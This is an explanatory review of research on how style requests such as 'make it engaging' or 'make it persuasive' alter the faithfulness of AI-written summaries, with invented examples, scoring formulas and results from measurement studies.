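# How Requests for Style Affect the Factual Faithfulness of AI Summaries and Rewrites

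## What faithfulness means, and what a style request asks for

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize and rewrite research papers, news stories, medical reports and company accounts. They often ask for a style too, such as a short summary, a lively rewrite, or the strongest possible case for something. A model can usually produce the requested style, but the result may not match the source text. Researchers who study this match call it faithfulness.

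A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a research report contains this passage:

> We followed 412 adults aged 65 and over with mild insomnia for twelve weeks. Those who chose to drink tart cherry juice in the evening reported sleeping about 20 minutes longer per night than those who did not. The juice may improve sleep, but participants decided for themselves whether to drink it, and we did not measure their sleep directly. Juice drinkers also reported more stomach upset.

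Here are four versions that a model might return. Italics mark the wording that has no support in the source.

| Request | Version |
|---|---|
| Summarize this. | In a twelve-week study of 412 adults aged 65 and over with mild insomnia, those who chose to drink tart cherry juice in the evening reported about 20 minutes more sleep per night. The juice may improve sleep, but participants chose it for themselves and the researchers did not measure sleep directly. Juice drinkers reported more stomach upset. |
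| Make it engaging. | *Margaret, 71, used to lie awake watching the clock until she tried tart cherry juice.* *Tart cherries contain melatonin, a hormone that helps regulate sleep.* In a study of 412 older adults with mild insomnia, those who chose to drink the juice in the evening reported sleeping about 20 minutes longer. They also reported more upset stomachs. |
| Keep it to one sentence. | Among 412 adults aged 65 and over with mild insomnia, those who drank tart cherry juice in the evening reported about 20 minutes more sleep per night. |
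| Make it persuasive. | Sleeping badly? A *randomized trial has proved that* tart cherry juice *adds* 20 minutes to *your* night. *Pour yourself a glass this evening.* |

### Faithful and factual

A summary or rewrite is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. A claim is unsupported if a reader could neither find it in the source nor infer it from the source. Both the first version and the one-sentence version are faithful by this definition, even though the one-sentence version would lead many readers to think that the juice caused the result.

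A statement is factual if it is true, whatever the source contains. Tart cherries do contain melatonin, so that sentence is factual, but it is unfaithful because nothing in the passage supports it. If the researchers had made an arithmetic error and the real difference was two minutes, the plain summary, which gives 20 minutes, would be false but still faithful.

A model can also make a summary unfaithful by correcting an error in the source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, planted errors in 1,000 Wikipedia passages and asked models to summarize or rephrase them. In their example, a student's text describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that places him in ancient China is factually correct but misrepresents the student's work, and it hides the mistake from a teacher who needs to see it to mark the essay. When the planted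 error was closely related to the right word (Bohr for Einstein, say), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, restored the correct fact in a little over 5% of cases when summarizing. The rate was nearly 12% for errors in the first quarter of a document.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two standards into symbols. They worked with quiz questions, for which a dataset supplies a set of reference answers R. Write R ⊨ c when the reference supports a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. An answer then fails on

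- faithfulness, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- factual correctness, if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or any specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is false.

The tests agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They disagree when a correct answer includes an extra true detail, like the melatonin sentence. That answer fails the first test and passes the second. The second test assumes that the reference is right, which is reasonable for a quiz. But it gives the wrong result in the Confucius example, where the corrected summary is true but would fail because it contradicts its source. For summaries, it is cleaner to define factuality without reference to the source.

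### Contradiction and addition

The "randomized trial" in the persuasive version contradicts the source, in which participants chose for themselves. Margaret and the melatonin are additions that contradict nothing in the source. The older technical terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, in which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used "hallucination" for any unsupported part of a summary. They called a hallucination intrinsic when it misrepresents material from the source and extrinsic when it brings in material the source lacks. These terms match contradiction and addition closely but not exactly. For example, they classed an error as intrinsic when a summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, although the article left open whether he was.

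Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems far weaker than today's. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, and extrinsic hallucinations appeared in more than three times as many summaries as intrinsic ones. Of the sentences written by the BBC's own journalists, 77% also contained something absent from the article, because they served as introductions and included facts that the journalists did not repeat further down. The journalists' additions were presumably true, whereas over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

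Maynez and colleagues did not regard a true addition as a fault. They observed that an engaging sports report draws on an understanding of the game "to provide color and context". They also reported that the field had reached no consensus, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its categories as still unsettled. There is still good reason to count true additions as unfaithful, because a reader who asks for a summary assumes its contents come from the source and cannot tell a true addition from a false one without checking.

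### Four kinds of damage

To describe how claims mislead, it is more useful to divide them into invented detail, raised certainty, overgeneralization, and misleading omission than into contradictions of the source and additions to it. People make all four kinds of error too. Heston (2024), in *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media*, compared news reports of 50 randomized trials with the trials and found seven reports that overstated the conclusions. Those seven contain examples of all four errors.

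Invented detail is a person, such as Margaret, or an event, figure, quotation or result that the source lacks. In one of Heston's cases, the trial found only that patients survived longer without a recurrence, but the journalist also reported a reduction in deaths.

Raised certainty means changing "may improve" to "improves". In one of Heston's news reports, a supplement "might" reduce cardiovascular events according to the text, but the headline omitted the "might". Certainty distortion is the broader term for a shift in expressed confidence in either direction. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, treat it as separate from factuality. A related distortion changes an association into a cause. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, score causality and certainty separately because the two can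 move in opposite directions. In one of their examples, a paper reported a correlation between fathers talking about weight and their adolescent children dieting. The retelling claimed that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders, which made the causal claim stronger but the wording more tentative.

That retelling also turned fathers into parents. This is overgeneralization, which means drawing a broader conclusion than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, look for three signs of it: the summary replaces a specific group with a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), changes the past tense to the present, or turns a description into a recommendation. The persuasive version of the cherry juice study does all three in two sentences. Peters and Chin-Yee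 accept that good evidence can justify broad statements, but they object to summaries that go further than the scientists did.

Omission is harder to pin down, because every summary leaves things out. An omission misleads when the missing information would have changed the reader's conclusion. The one-sentence version omits the stomach upset and the fact that participants decided for themselves whether to drink the juice. Nothing in it is in italics, because missing information leaves no words to inspect. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) identify this as the central difficulty in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of compressed financial disclosures, describes models that kept the headline results but dropped the caveats and comparisons a reader needs to interpret them. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews and reports that misleading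 headlines usually stayed on topic but shifted its implication, and that adding a little background was often enough to repair them.

Some researchers count omission as unfaithfulness. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting hallucinations, does so when the task calls for a complete account. Under the definition above, a short summary can get a perfect faithfulness score and still mislead by leaving something out.

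### The human precedent

Science writers exaggerated findings long before language models existed. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities, and 668 news stories, with the underlying papers. Like a test of faithfulness, it used the paper as the baseline without assuming that the paper was right. Of the press releases to which each comparison applied, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, and 36% inflated the relevance of animal or cell studies to humans. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*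 (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis on releases from 2014 and 2015 and found lower rates of exaggeration for causal claims (27%) and human relevance (21%). For both, exaggeration in the release was again strongly linked to exaggeration in the news, but the link for advice did not replicate. The news reports that Wührl and colleagues studied stated 33% of findings with more certainty than the papers did, and 42.5% more generally. The newest study, *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* (Eagle and Sherry, 2026), found stronger causal language than in the abstract in 39 of 61 press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. However, its score only averages points for words such as "cause" and "linked", regardless of context.

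### What a style request asks for

A style request is an instruction about how to write that does not ask for new facts, such as "make this engaging," "keep it brief," "argue for it," or "write it like a newspaper." "Add a quotation from a patient" is not a style request because it asks for additional content.

Wording alone can satisfy many style requests. A writer can choose shorter words, put the finding first or open with a question. Even "make it engaging" may need no more than this:

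> Tart cherry juice might help older people with mild insomnia. Those who drank it in the evening reported sleeping about 20 minutes more a night. But the researchers didn't measure sleep directly, the 412 people in the study chose for themselves whether to drink the juice, and those who did reported more upset stomachs.

Other requests carry expectations about content. Magazine features open on a person, news stories quote somebody, and advertisements cite statistics and satisfied customers. The cherry juice passage has no named patient, no quotation and very few numbers. A writer who must produce one of these genres from that passage alone can drop the convention, which weakens the style, or fill the gap. A reporter can fill it by phoning someone, but a model has to draw on its training, search if it has the tools, or invent something, and the source supports none of these additions. Whether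 a request creates such a gap also depends on the source, since an interview transcript, for example, offers plenty of quotations.

A request for brevity requires cutting material but not adding any. Hedges and caveats are easy to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. A request to persuade encourages both adding evidence for the case and omitting evidence against it.

Studies of press releases give some reason to doubt that writing must exaggerate to appeal. Sumner and colleagues found that 57% of releases with overstated causal claims won news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference well within chance. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial on 312 press releases, proposing more cautious claims for some and explicit caveats for others. Coverage was 55% whether or not they proposed more cautious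 claims, but the trial was a weak test because many of the untouched releases were already cautious. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. Coverage also measures what journalists pick up, which may differ from what readers enjoy.

Still, high rates of overstatement do not seem inevitable. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of releases with causal overstatements fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after the publicity around the first study. They caution that the drop may be due to chance. They believe that most exaggeration is unintentional and arises from "the desire to be impactful, clear and accessible", which is very close to what a style request asks for.

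### Why the question needs a neutral control

Models make all these errors even when nobody asks for a style. The corrected facts that Li and colleagues found came in response to instructions as plain as "Summarize the given text". Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings, depending on the model. Of the 100 medical abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 20 contained a broad conclusion of the kind described above. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarize them, 65 of its 100 summaries contained one.

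Suppose the same model's engaging summaries contained 70 broad conclusions, compared with 65 in its plain summaries and 20 in the abstracts. Measured against the abstracts, the request for engaging summaries would seem to have added 50 broad conclusions, when it added only five. Isolating the effect of style therefore requires a neutral control, which is an output by the same model from the same source without the style instruction. The control prompt can be very short. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) used the single word "Summarise", followed by a colon and the text.

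No prompt is entirely neutral, though. "Summarize" is already a request for brevity, so an experiment on brevity needs a longer summary as its control. For an experiment on newspaper style, a paraphrase of similar length is a better control. A longer output also contains more claims and so more chances of error, so a raw count of unsupported claims can make a wordy style look less faithful than it is.

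## How faithfulness is measured, and which errors the measures miss

Researchers who compare a styled text with a neutral control must choose how to score both, and that choice can determine which one looks more faithful. Most studies use a small model that tests whether the source entails each sentence, a claim-by-claim check, or a large language model that grades the text against a rubric.

### Entailment scoring

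A source entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the source is. Natural language inference models are trained on pairs of sentences to recognize entailment, and they do badly on whole articles. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which such a model assigned a probability of 0.91 to a document entailing its three-sentence summary, although the document didn't support the last sentence.

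Their solution was to compare sentences. The simpler version of SummaC pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages the results. If e(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence dᵢ entails summary sentence sⱼ, and the summary has N sentences, then

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ)

In the example, the best scores for the three sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 0.985. A trained version of SummaC uses all the scores for a sentence instead of only the best one. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of human labels. Balanced accuracy averages a checker's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gets 50%.

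AlignScore, from 2023, is a newer relative, a model fine-tuned to judge how well the information in one text matches another.

SummaC has two weaknesses that matter when studying style requests. It checks each summary sentence against one source sentence at a time, so it can score a sentence as unsupported when it correctly combines information from two. It also averages the sentence scores, so one invented sentence among twenty supported ones barely lowers the result.

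### Checking claims one at a time

A sentence can contain several claims, only one of which is wrong. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary sentence saying that airlines argue weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree." That sentence makes four claims: the airlines' view of weather, their view of labor, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the source, the expert accepts that airlines cannot control the weather and disputes only the point about labor, so the claim that experts disagree about weather is the only one of the four without support.

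FActScore, also from 2023, automates this. A language model breaks a text into "atomic facts" and checks each one against evidence. FActScore was designed for biographies and used outside documents as evidence, so in its original form it measures factuality. Researchers who study summaries use the source text instead. The method requires many checks. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

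MiniCheck is a small fact-checking model. Its training data includes claims that a document supports only when two of its sentences are combined, along with copies of the document that lack one of those sentences. On a benchmark of ten human-labeled datasets, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. It did so by checking whole sentences, without first splitting them into atomic facts. It labels each sentence only as supported or unsupported, so it doesn't distinguish sentences that contradict the document from sentences that add information to it.

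### Grading by a language model

An LLM judge receives the source, the output and a rubric. G-Eval, a widely used version built on OpenAI's GPT models, rates qualities such as faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. FineSurE asks a language model about each sentence separately. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into claims and reports the fraction that are supported.

Researchers currently use all three approaches. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) scored summaries with SummaC, AlignScore and G-Eval. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) used MiniCheck for the main analysis because it performed almost as well as a GPT-4o judge and cost less.

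### Claim precision and the effect of a style

If an output makes n claims and the source supports s of them, then

claim precision P = s / n

unsupported claims U = n − s

The effect of a style is the difference from the neutral control for the same source, averaged over many sources:

ΔP = P(styled) − P(neutral), and ΔU = U(styled) − U(neutral)

Here are three more invented summaries of the cherry juice passage. Italics again mark unsupported wording.

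| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | In a twelve-week study of 412 adults aged 65 and over with mild insomnia, those who chose to drink tart cherry juice reported about 20 minutes more sleep a night. They also reported more stomach upset. The researchers did not measure sleep directly. |
| Vivid | A glass of tart cherry juice in the evening may improve sleep. For twelve weeks, researchers followed 412 adults aged 65 and over with mild insomnia. Those who chose the juice reported about 20 more minutes of sleep a night. *By the second week, some were sleeping until dawn.* *Tart cherries contain melatonin.* But the juice drinkers also reported more upset stomachs, and the researchers did not measure sleep directly. |
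| Brief | In a study of 412 adults aged 65 and over with mild insomnia, tart cherry juice drinkers reported about 20 minutes more sleep a night. |

The neutral version makes eight claims. Five cover the study's length, the number of participants, their age, their insomnia and the 20 minutes. The other three are the source's three warnings: the drinkers chose the juice, nobody measured their sleep directly, and they had more stomach upset. The vivid version makes all eight claims, plus two more from the source (the evening, and "may improve sleep") and two that are not in the source. The brief version keeps four. The table below scores all three versions against the ten facts in the source.

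| Measure | Neutral | Vivid | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Claim precision | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fully supported sentences | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Source facts included | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Warnings included | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The vivid request lowered claim precision by 0.17, while the brief request didn't lower it at all. But the vivid version includes the most source facts of the three, and the brief version includes the fewest. The brief version may also mislead readers most, because it omits the fact that the drinkers chose the juice themselves. People who choose cherry juice may sleep differently anyway from people who don't.

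The score also depends on the unit of measurement. Joining the two unsupported sentences with "and" would raise the share of fully supported sentences from 4 of 6 (0.67) to 4 of 5 (0.80) without making the text more faithful.

Length can bias the comparison for or against longer texts. If the vivid version had a longer source to draw on and included another twelve supported claims, its precision would rise to 22 of 24, or 0.92, with both unsupported claims still there. A pass-or-fail score favors shorter texts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of getting any given claim wrong, whatever the style. Its text will be error-free 92% of the time with four claims, 85% with eight, and 78% with twelve. The briefest style looks safest even though the error rate per claim is the same. Reporting both P and U helps, and so does a control of about the same length, but neither shows what a short text has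 left out.

### What some rubrics excuse

A score also depends on what the grader's instructions count as an error. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for comparing summarizers. To help people label each summary sentence, one copy of a language model argued that the sentence was faithful, another argued that it was not, and an "adjudicator" weighed the arguments. Under the adjudicator's instructions, a sentence counts as consistent even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details.

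The rule makes sense for this benchmark because it scores omission separately, with a completeness score that measures the share of a document's key facts that the summary contains. GPT-4o's English summaries scored 86% for faithfulness but only 50% for completeness. An experiment on brevity that used only the faithfulness score would miss most of what brevity removes. Even the completeness score may miss a lost caveat, because the benchmark sorts the key facts of medical papers into findings, experiments, disease descriptions, treatment and prevention, with no category for limitations, and gives every key fact equal weight.

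The adjudicator must also accept broader terms in place of specific ones, or the reverse, provided that the sentence maintains "the original information." This rule is harder to defend. Replacing "robin" with "bird" is harmless in "a robin sang at dawn," but not in "robins sing at dawn," because what is true of robins may not be true of birds in general. Scientific conclusions are usually generalizations like the second example, so a finding about people over 65 does not support the same finding about adults. Moving to a narrower term can add detail that the source lacks, as when "a bird" becomes "a robin." A strict grader could reject such changes for not maintaining the original information, but the rule encourages a lenient grader to accept them. That may do little harm in summaries of hotel bookings, which the benchmark includes, but it makes the rubric unsuitable for measuring overgeneralization.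 The rubric is stricter about emphasis, since the models that argue each side must check whether words such as "only" and "most" match the source.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied how well models check a scientific claim against a table or figure, and whether rewording the claim affects the verdict. To confirm that the rewordings kept the meaning, they asked annotators to imagine evidence that would support one version but not the other. By that test, "20% better" and "approximately 20% better" differ in meaning. Yet their guidelines list "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as having the same meaning and differing only in tone.

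This rule is defensible if the only question is which method has the higher number, since no table can show that a result is arguable. But it conflicts with the guidelines' own test. A method that wins on eight datasets out of ten arguably outperforms its rival, but does not do so consistently. The rule would be a serious mistake in a study of certainty distortion, because a persuasive rewrite that changed "arguably" to "consistently" would pass.

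The HalluScan judge is prompted to check each claim against the context provided "and general knowledge." This standard is reasonable for answers to open questions, but in a summary it would allow the melatonin sentence, which is true but absent from the source.

A general faithfulness score can miss raised certainty, overgeneralization and misleading omission. Studies of these errors use more specific methods, such as comparing the certainty of paired statements or coding whether each conclusion is broader than the source's.

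### How reliable are the human labels?

Researchers test automatic scores against human judgments, which have problems of their own. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but ask people for a single verdict on the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this strict rule. They had five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the labels either by the minimum, so that one unfaithful sentence fails the summary, or by the mean, which gives partial credit. The human verdicts correlated better with the mean for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. It seems people often pass a summary that is mostly faithful.

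That inference depends on the models' sentence labels, which disagreed with a human reviewer's on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and benchmark. More convincing evidence comes from a direct check by Zhang, Feng and Zhou, who looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged an error. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries people had labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer reread 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of the errors were stray website text, but others were invented details and overstatements.

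This matters for style because an annotator might pass a text like the vivid cherry juice summary, which has ten good claims and two bad ones. It also complicates the tests of automatic scores because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a score can agree well with lenient labels by being equally lenient.

Human annotators also disagree about faithfulness. In the benchmark by Min and colleagues, three annotators judged each sentence. Their agreement on faithfulness was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 on whether a summary contained a given fact. For medical papers, agreement on faithfulness fell to 0.46. The four researchers who checked rewrites for Wu and colleagues reached only 0.25 on a similar scale. That figure exaggerates their disagreement, because most rewrites received the same label, and much of the agreement is then counted as chance. An alternative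 statistic gave 0.71. Still, one researcher saw a change of meaning in 5% of the rewrites and another in 33%, so a study that relied on one of them could have reported about seven times as many changes as a study that relied on the other.

Help from a language model can make annotators more consistent without making them more accurate. In an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, annotators saw a single model's verdict before giving their own. When Min and colleagues had two experts relabel a sample, 95% of the annotators' mistakes matched the model's verdict. The two-sided debate, which was meant to prevent this, raised the annotators' balanced accuracy from 80% to 93%, measured against the experts' labels.

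### How well do automatic scores agree with people?

Agreement between automatic scores and human labels varies widely with the kind of text. Min and colleagues correlated four automatic scores with their human labels for English summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score and the labels rise and fall exactly together.

| Score | News | Medical papers | Government reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews |
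|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| MiniCheck | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| G-Eval | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| FineSurE | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

No score is best in every case, and the small, cheap models are competitive with the judges built on GPT-4o. The exact numbers deserve some caution because another table in the same paper lists a different score for FineSurE on news, 0.74.

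Errors are harder to detect in summaries of long documents. Wan and colleagues combined eight sets of human labels for such summaries. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy averaged between 57% and 63%, depending on how they combined its verdicts, and GPT-4o's averaged at best 64%. Those averages are closer to guessing than to reliable detection, although both did much better on some of the datasets. Rearranging the documents in GPT-4o's input changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 percentage points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

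LLM judges can also give scores so uniformly high that the effect of a style would barely show. Yuan and Zhang compared five ways of producing summaries. G-Eval gave all five between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, while people using the same rubric gave them between 3.98 and 4.42. People rated GPT-5's summaries most faithful, but G-Eval gave them its lowest score. The method that people rated least faithful, which extracts key sentences and then summarizes them, tied for G-Eval's highest score.

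Tests with planted errors support the same conclusion. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a 2024 test called FBI, whose developers deliberately made answers worse in factual accuracy and three other respects. On average, LLM judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time, though they did better when given a reference answer.

An imperfect grader can still measure the effect of a style if its error rates are the same on both texts. Suppose it wrongly rejects a tenth of supported claims and wrongly accepts a tenth of unsupported ones. On average, the neutral cherry juice summary would score 0.90 instead of 1.00, and the vivid one 0.77 instead of 0.83. The measured effect shrinks from −0.17 to −0.13 but keeps its direction. In general, a grader that wrongly rejects a fraction a of supported claims and wrongly accepts a fraction b of unsupported ones will, on average, measure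 (1 − a − b) times the true effect. The problem is more serious when the style itself changes a or b, because the grader's scores can then show an effect where none exists or hide a real one.

There is some evidence that length does this. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) tested how common scores respond to controlled changes in summaries of scientific papers. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to lengthen and shorten summaries without changing the information. FActScore fell by more than 5% in both cases. The drop after lengthening may partly reflect a real loss of faithfulness, if Llama added claims of its own, but the drop after shortening is harder to explain that way.

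When Llama itself graded the summaries for consistency with the source, its ratings hardly changed with length, but this stability may reflect a lack of sensitivity. In another test, Cachola and her coauthors added as many as five sentences from unrelated papers. Any measure of faithfulness should fall with each addition, but Llama's consistency rating fell at only about a fifth of the steps. FActScore did better, falling at three steps in five.

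Some of the failures that Cachola and colleagues report don't count against using a score to measure faithfulness. They were looking for a measure of how well a summary serves a particular reader, so they expected scores to fall when Llama rewrote a summary for a different audience. But a summary rewritten for journalists can still be faithful, so a faithfulness score need not fall. FActScore, which wasn't built to measure usefulness, did no better than chance at predicting which summaries 20 volunteers would find more useful.

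### Do judges favor polished or confident prose?

Presentation affects how LLM judges rate overall quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted in Markdown, the markup used for headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

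*JudgeProfile* (2026) looked at which qualities of a response predict a judge's preference. Judges preferred the more assertive of two responses 65% of the time, the more vivid one 64% and the more enthusiastic one 63%. They chose the response with more hallucination 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. These are correlations, and a vivid response may also be more detailed. Judges also preferred the more qualified response 65% of the time, so they do not simply dislike caution. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone using a general preference score to compare a lively text with a plain one.

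Asking specifically about faithfulness might reduce the bias. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a simple test of this, in which a judge is shown the same correct answer twice, once with a bullet point in front, and asked which version is more faithful. The two are equally faithful, so a consistent preference for the bulleted version would be a bias. However, the result depends on the answer's length, and adding a bullet point is a much smaller change than a vivid rewrite.

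The closest evidence on confident wording, from Wu and colleagues, suggests that it can make models less likely to accept a claim, not more. They had a language model rewrite scientific claims to sound more convincing to reviewers, or more cautious, and told it not to alter the facts. Eleven models checked each claim against two versions of a table or figure, one that supported it and one that the researchers had altered to refute it. The convincing wording made six of the eleven models less likely to accept supported claims, by 3 to 7 percentage points. The cautious wording made all eleven more likely to accept claims, including refuted ones, by 2 to 9 points. Few verdicts changed, because the models were usually confident to begin with.

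Some of this is justified, since a stronger claim needs stronger evidence, and the annotators thought that about a quarter of the convincing rewrites had changed the meaning. The result also suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task. A judge that rates the quality of a whole text may give assertive prose higher scores and so understate the harm of a request to persuade, whereas a model that checks single claims seems more likely to err by accepting unsupported claims that are cautiously worded.

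## Experiments on rewriting for a livelier genre or another audience

Belem and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a livelier style changes claims. They compared news-style rewrites with paraphrases by the same models, but measured only certainty distortion, not invented detail or omission. Other researchers have studied edits to essays, medical summaries for different audiences, headlines, and stories about research, but their studies had weaker controls or did not measure faithfulness.

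### Scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers in fields such as biology, computer science and psychology. The models rewrote each finding in two ways, using prompts that did not mention accuracy. For the neutral control, the researchers asked for a one-sentence paraphrase that avoided copying phrases from the original. For the news version, they told the model to imagine it was a *New York Times* journalist and rewrite the finding as one sentence suitable for publication.

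In one finding, the researchers wrote that their studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate when it normally would not. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote in its news version that scientists "have discovered" this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the same verb, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence that".

To turn such differences into a rate, let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in a rewrite is

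δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. The rate of certainty distortion (CD) in a set of rewrites is the share for which δ is not zero:

CD = (rewrites with δ ≠ 0) / (all rewrites)

Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts in each pair directly, without telling it which was the source. They did not try to calculate c for each text, because models that score one sentence at a time tend to miss small differences. For example, an older classifier gave a certainty of 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. GPT-5.4-mini could rate either text as clearly or slightly more certain, or find no clear difference. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts favored the same text to different degrees, the weaker one counted.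 If they favored different texts, the pair counted as unchanged.

To check the judge, 129 annotators compared a sample of 240 pairs. They often disagreed about which text sounded more certain, and their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, while an annotator's verdicts correlated on average at 0.34 with those of the other annotators. The judge therefore matches a typical reader's impression at least as well as another reader would.

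The judge also finds some differences in certainty where there should be none. In a preliminary test with a slightly different prompt, Belem and colleagues gave it 100 pairs of texts they had designed to express equal certainty, and it consistently picked one text as more certain in 13 of them. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean half of all rewrites contain a real distortion. The gap between a styled version and its neutral control is more informative, because the judge's noise should affect both.

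This table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, news style | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
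| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News style raised the rate for all five models. The increase was 26.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 48.1% to 74.8%, but only 5.3 points for Llama 3.3, from 64.0% to 69.3%. With 397 findings, a gap of five to seven points could arise by chance, so the results for Llama and GPT-5.4-nano are weak evidence on their own. The consistent increase across models is more convincing. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, because the instruction to avoid copying phrases applied only to the paraphrases and could have raised their rate.

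Almost all of the added distortion was overstatement. Averaged over the five models, the share of rewrites that raised certainty rose from 26.7% for paraphrases to 39.7% for news style. The share that lowered it barely changed, from 23.9% to 24.6%.

Belem and colleagues repeated the measurement with a classifier that scores each sentence separately. News style again changed certainty more often than paraphrasing did for all five models, by an average of six points, but about two-thirds of the increase now came from rewrites that lowered certainty. The classifier is unreliable for judging the direction of a change, because its scores hardly moved when the researchers deliberately made sentences more certain. The LLM judge caught 91 of 100 such changes in the preliminary test. Both methods therefore support the claim that news style changes certainty more often than paraphrasing does, but only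 the LLM judge's results support the claim that news style mainly raises certainty.

Most of the changes were slight. Replacing "show" with "demonstrate" or "may be" with "is" can count as distortion. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge called one text clearly more certain, the rates for news style fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

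One model could also weaken a claim that another strengthened. A research team reported the "remarkable efficacy" of a drug delivery system it had tested on ovarian tumors in chicken eggs. Claude Haiku toned this down to "shows promise", while Llama turned it into "a breakthrough in ovarian cancer treatment".

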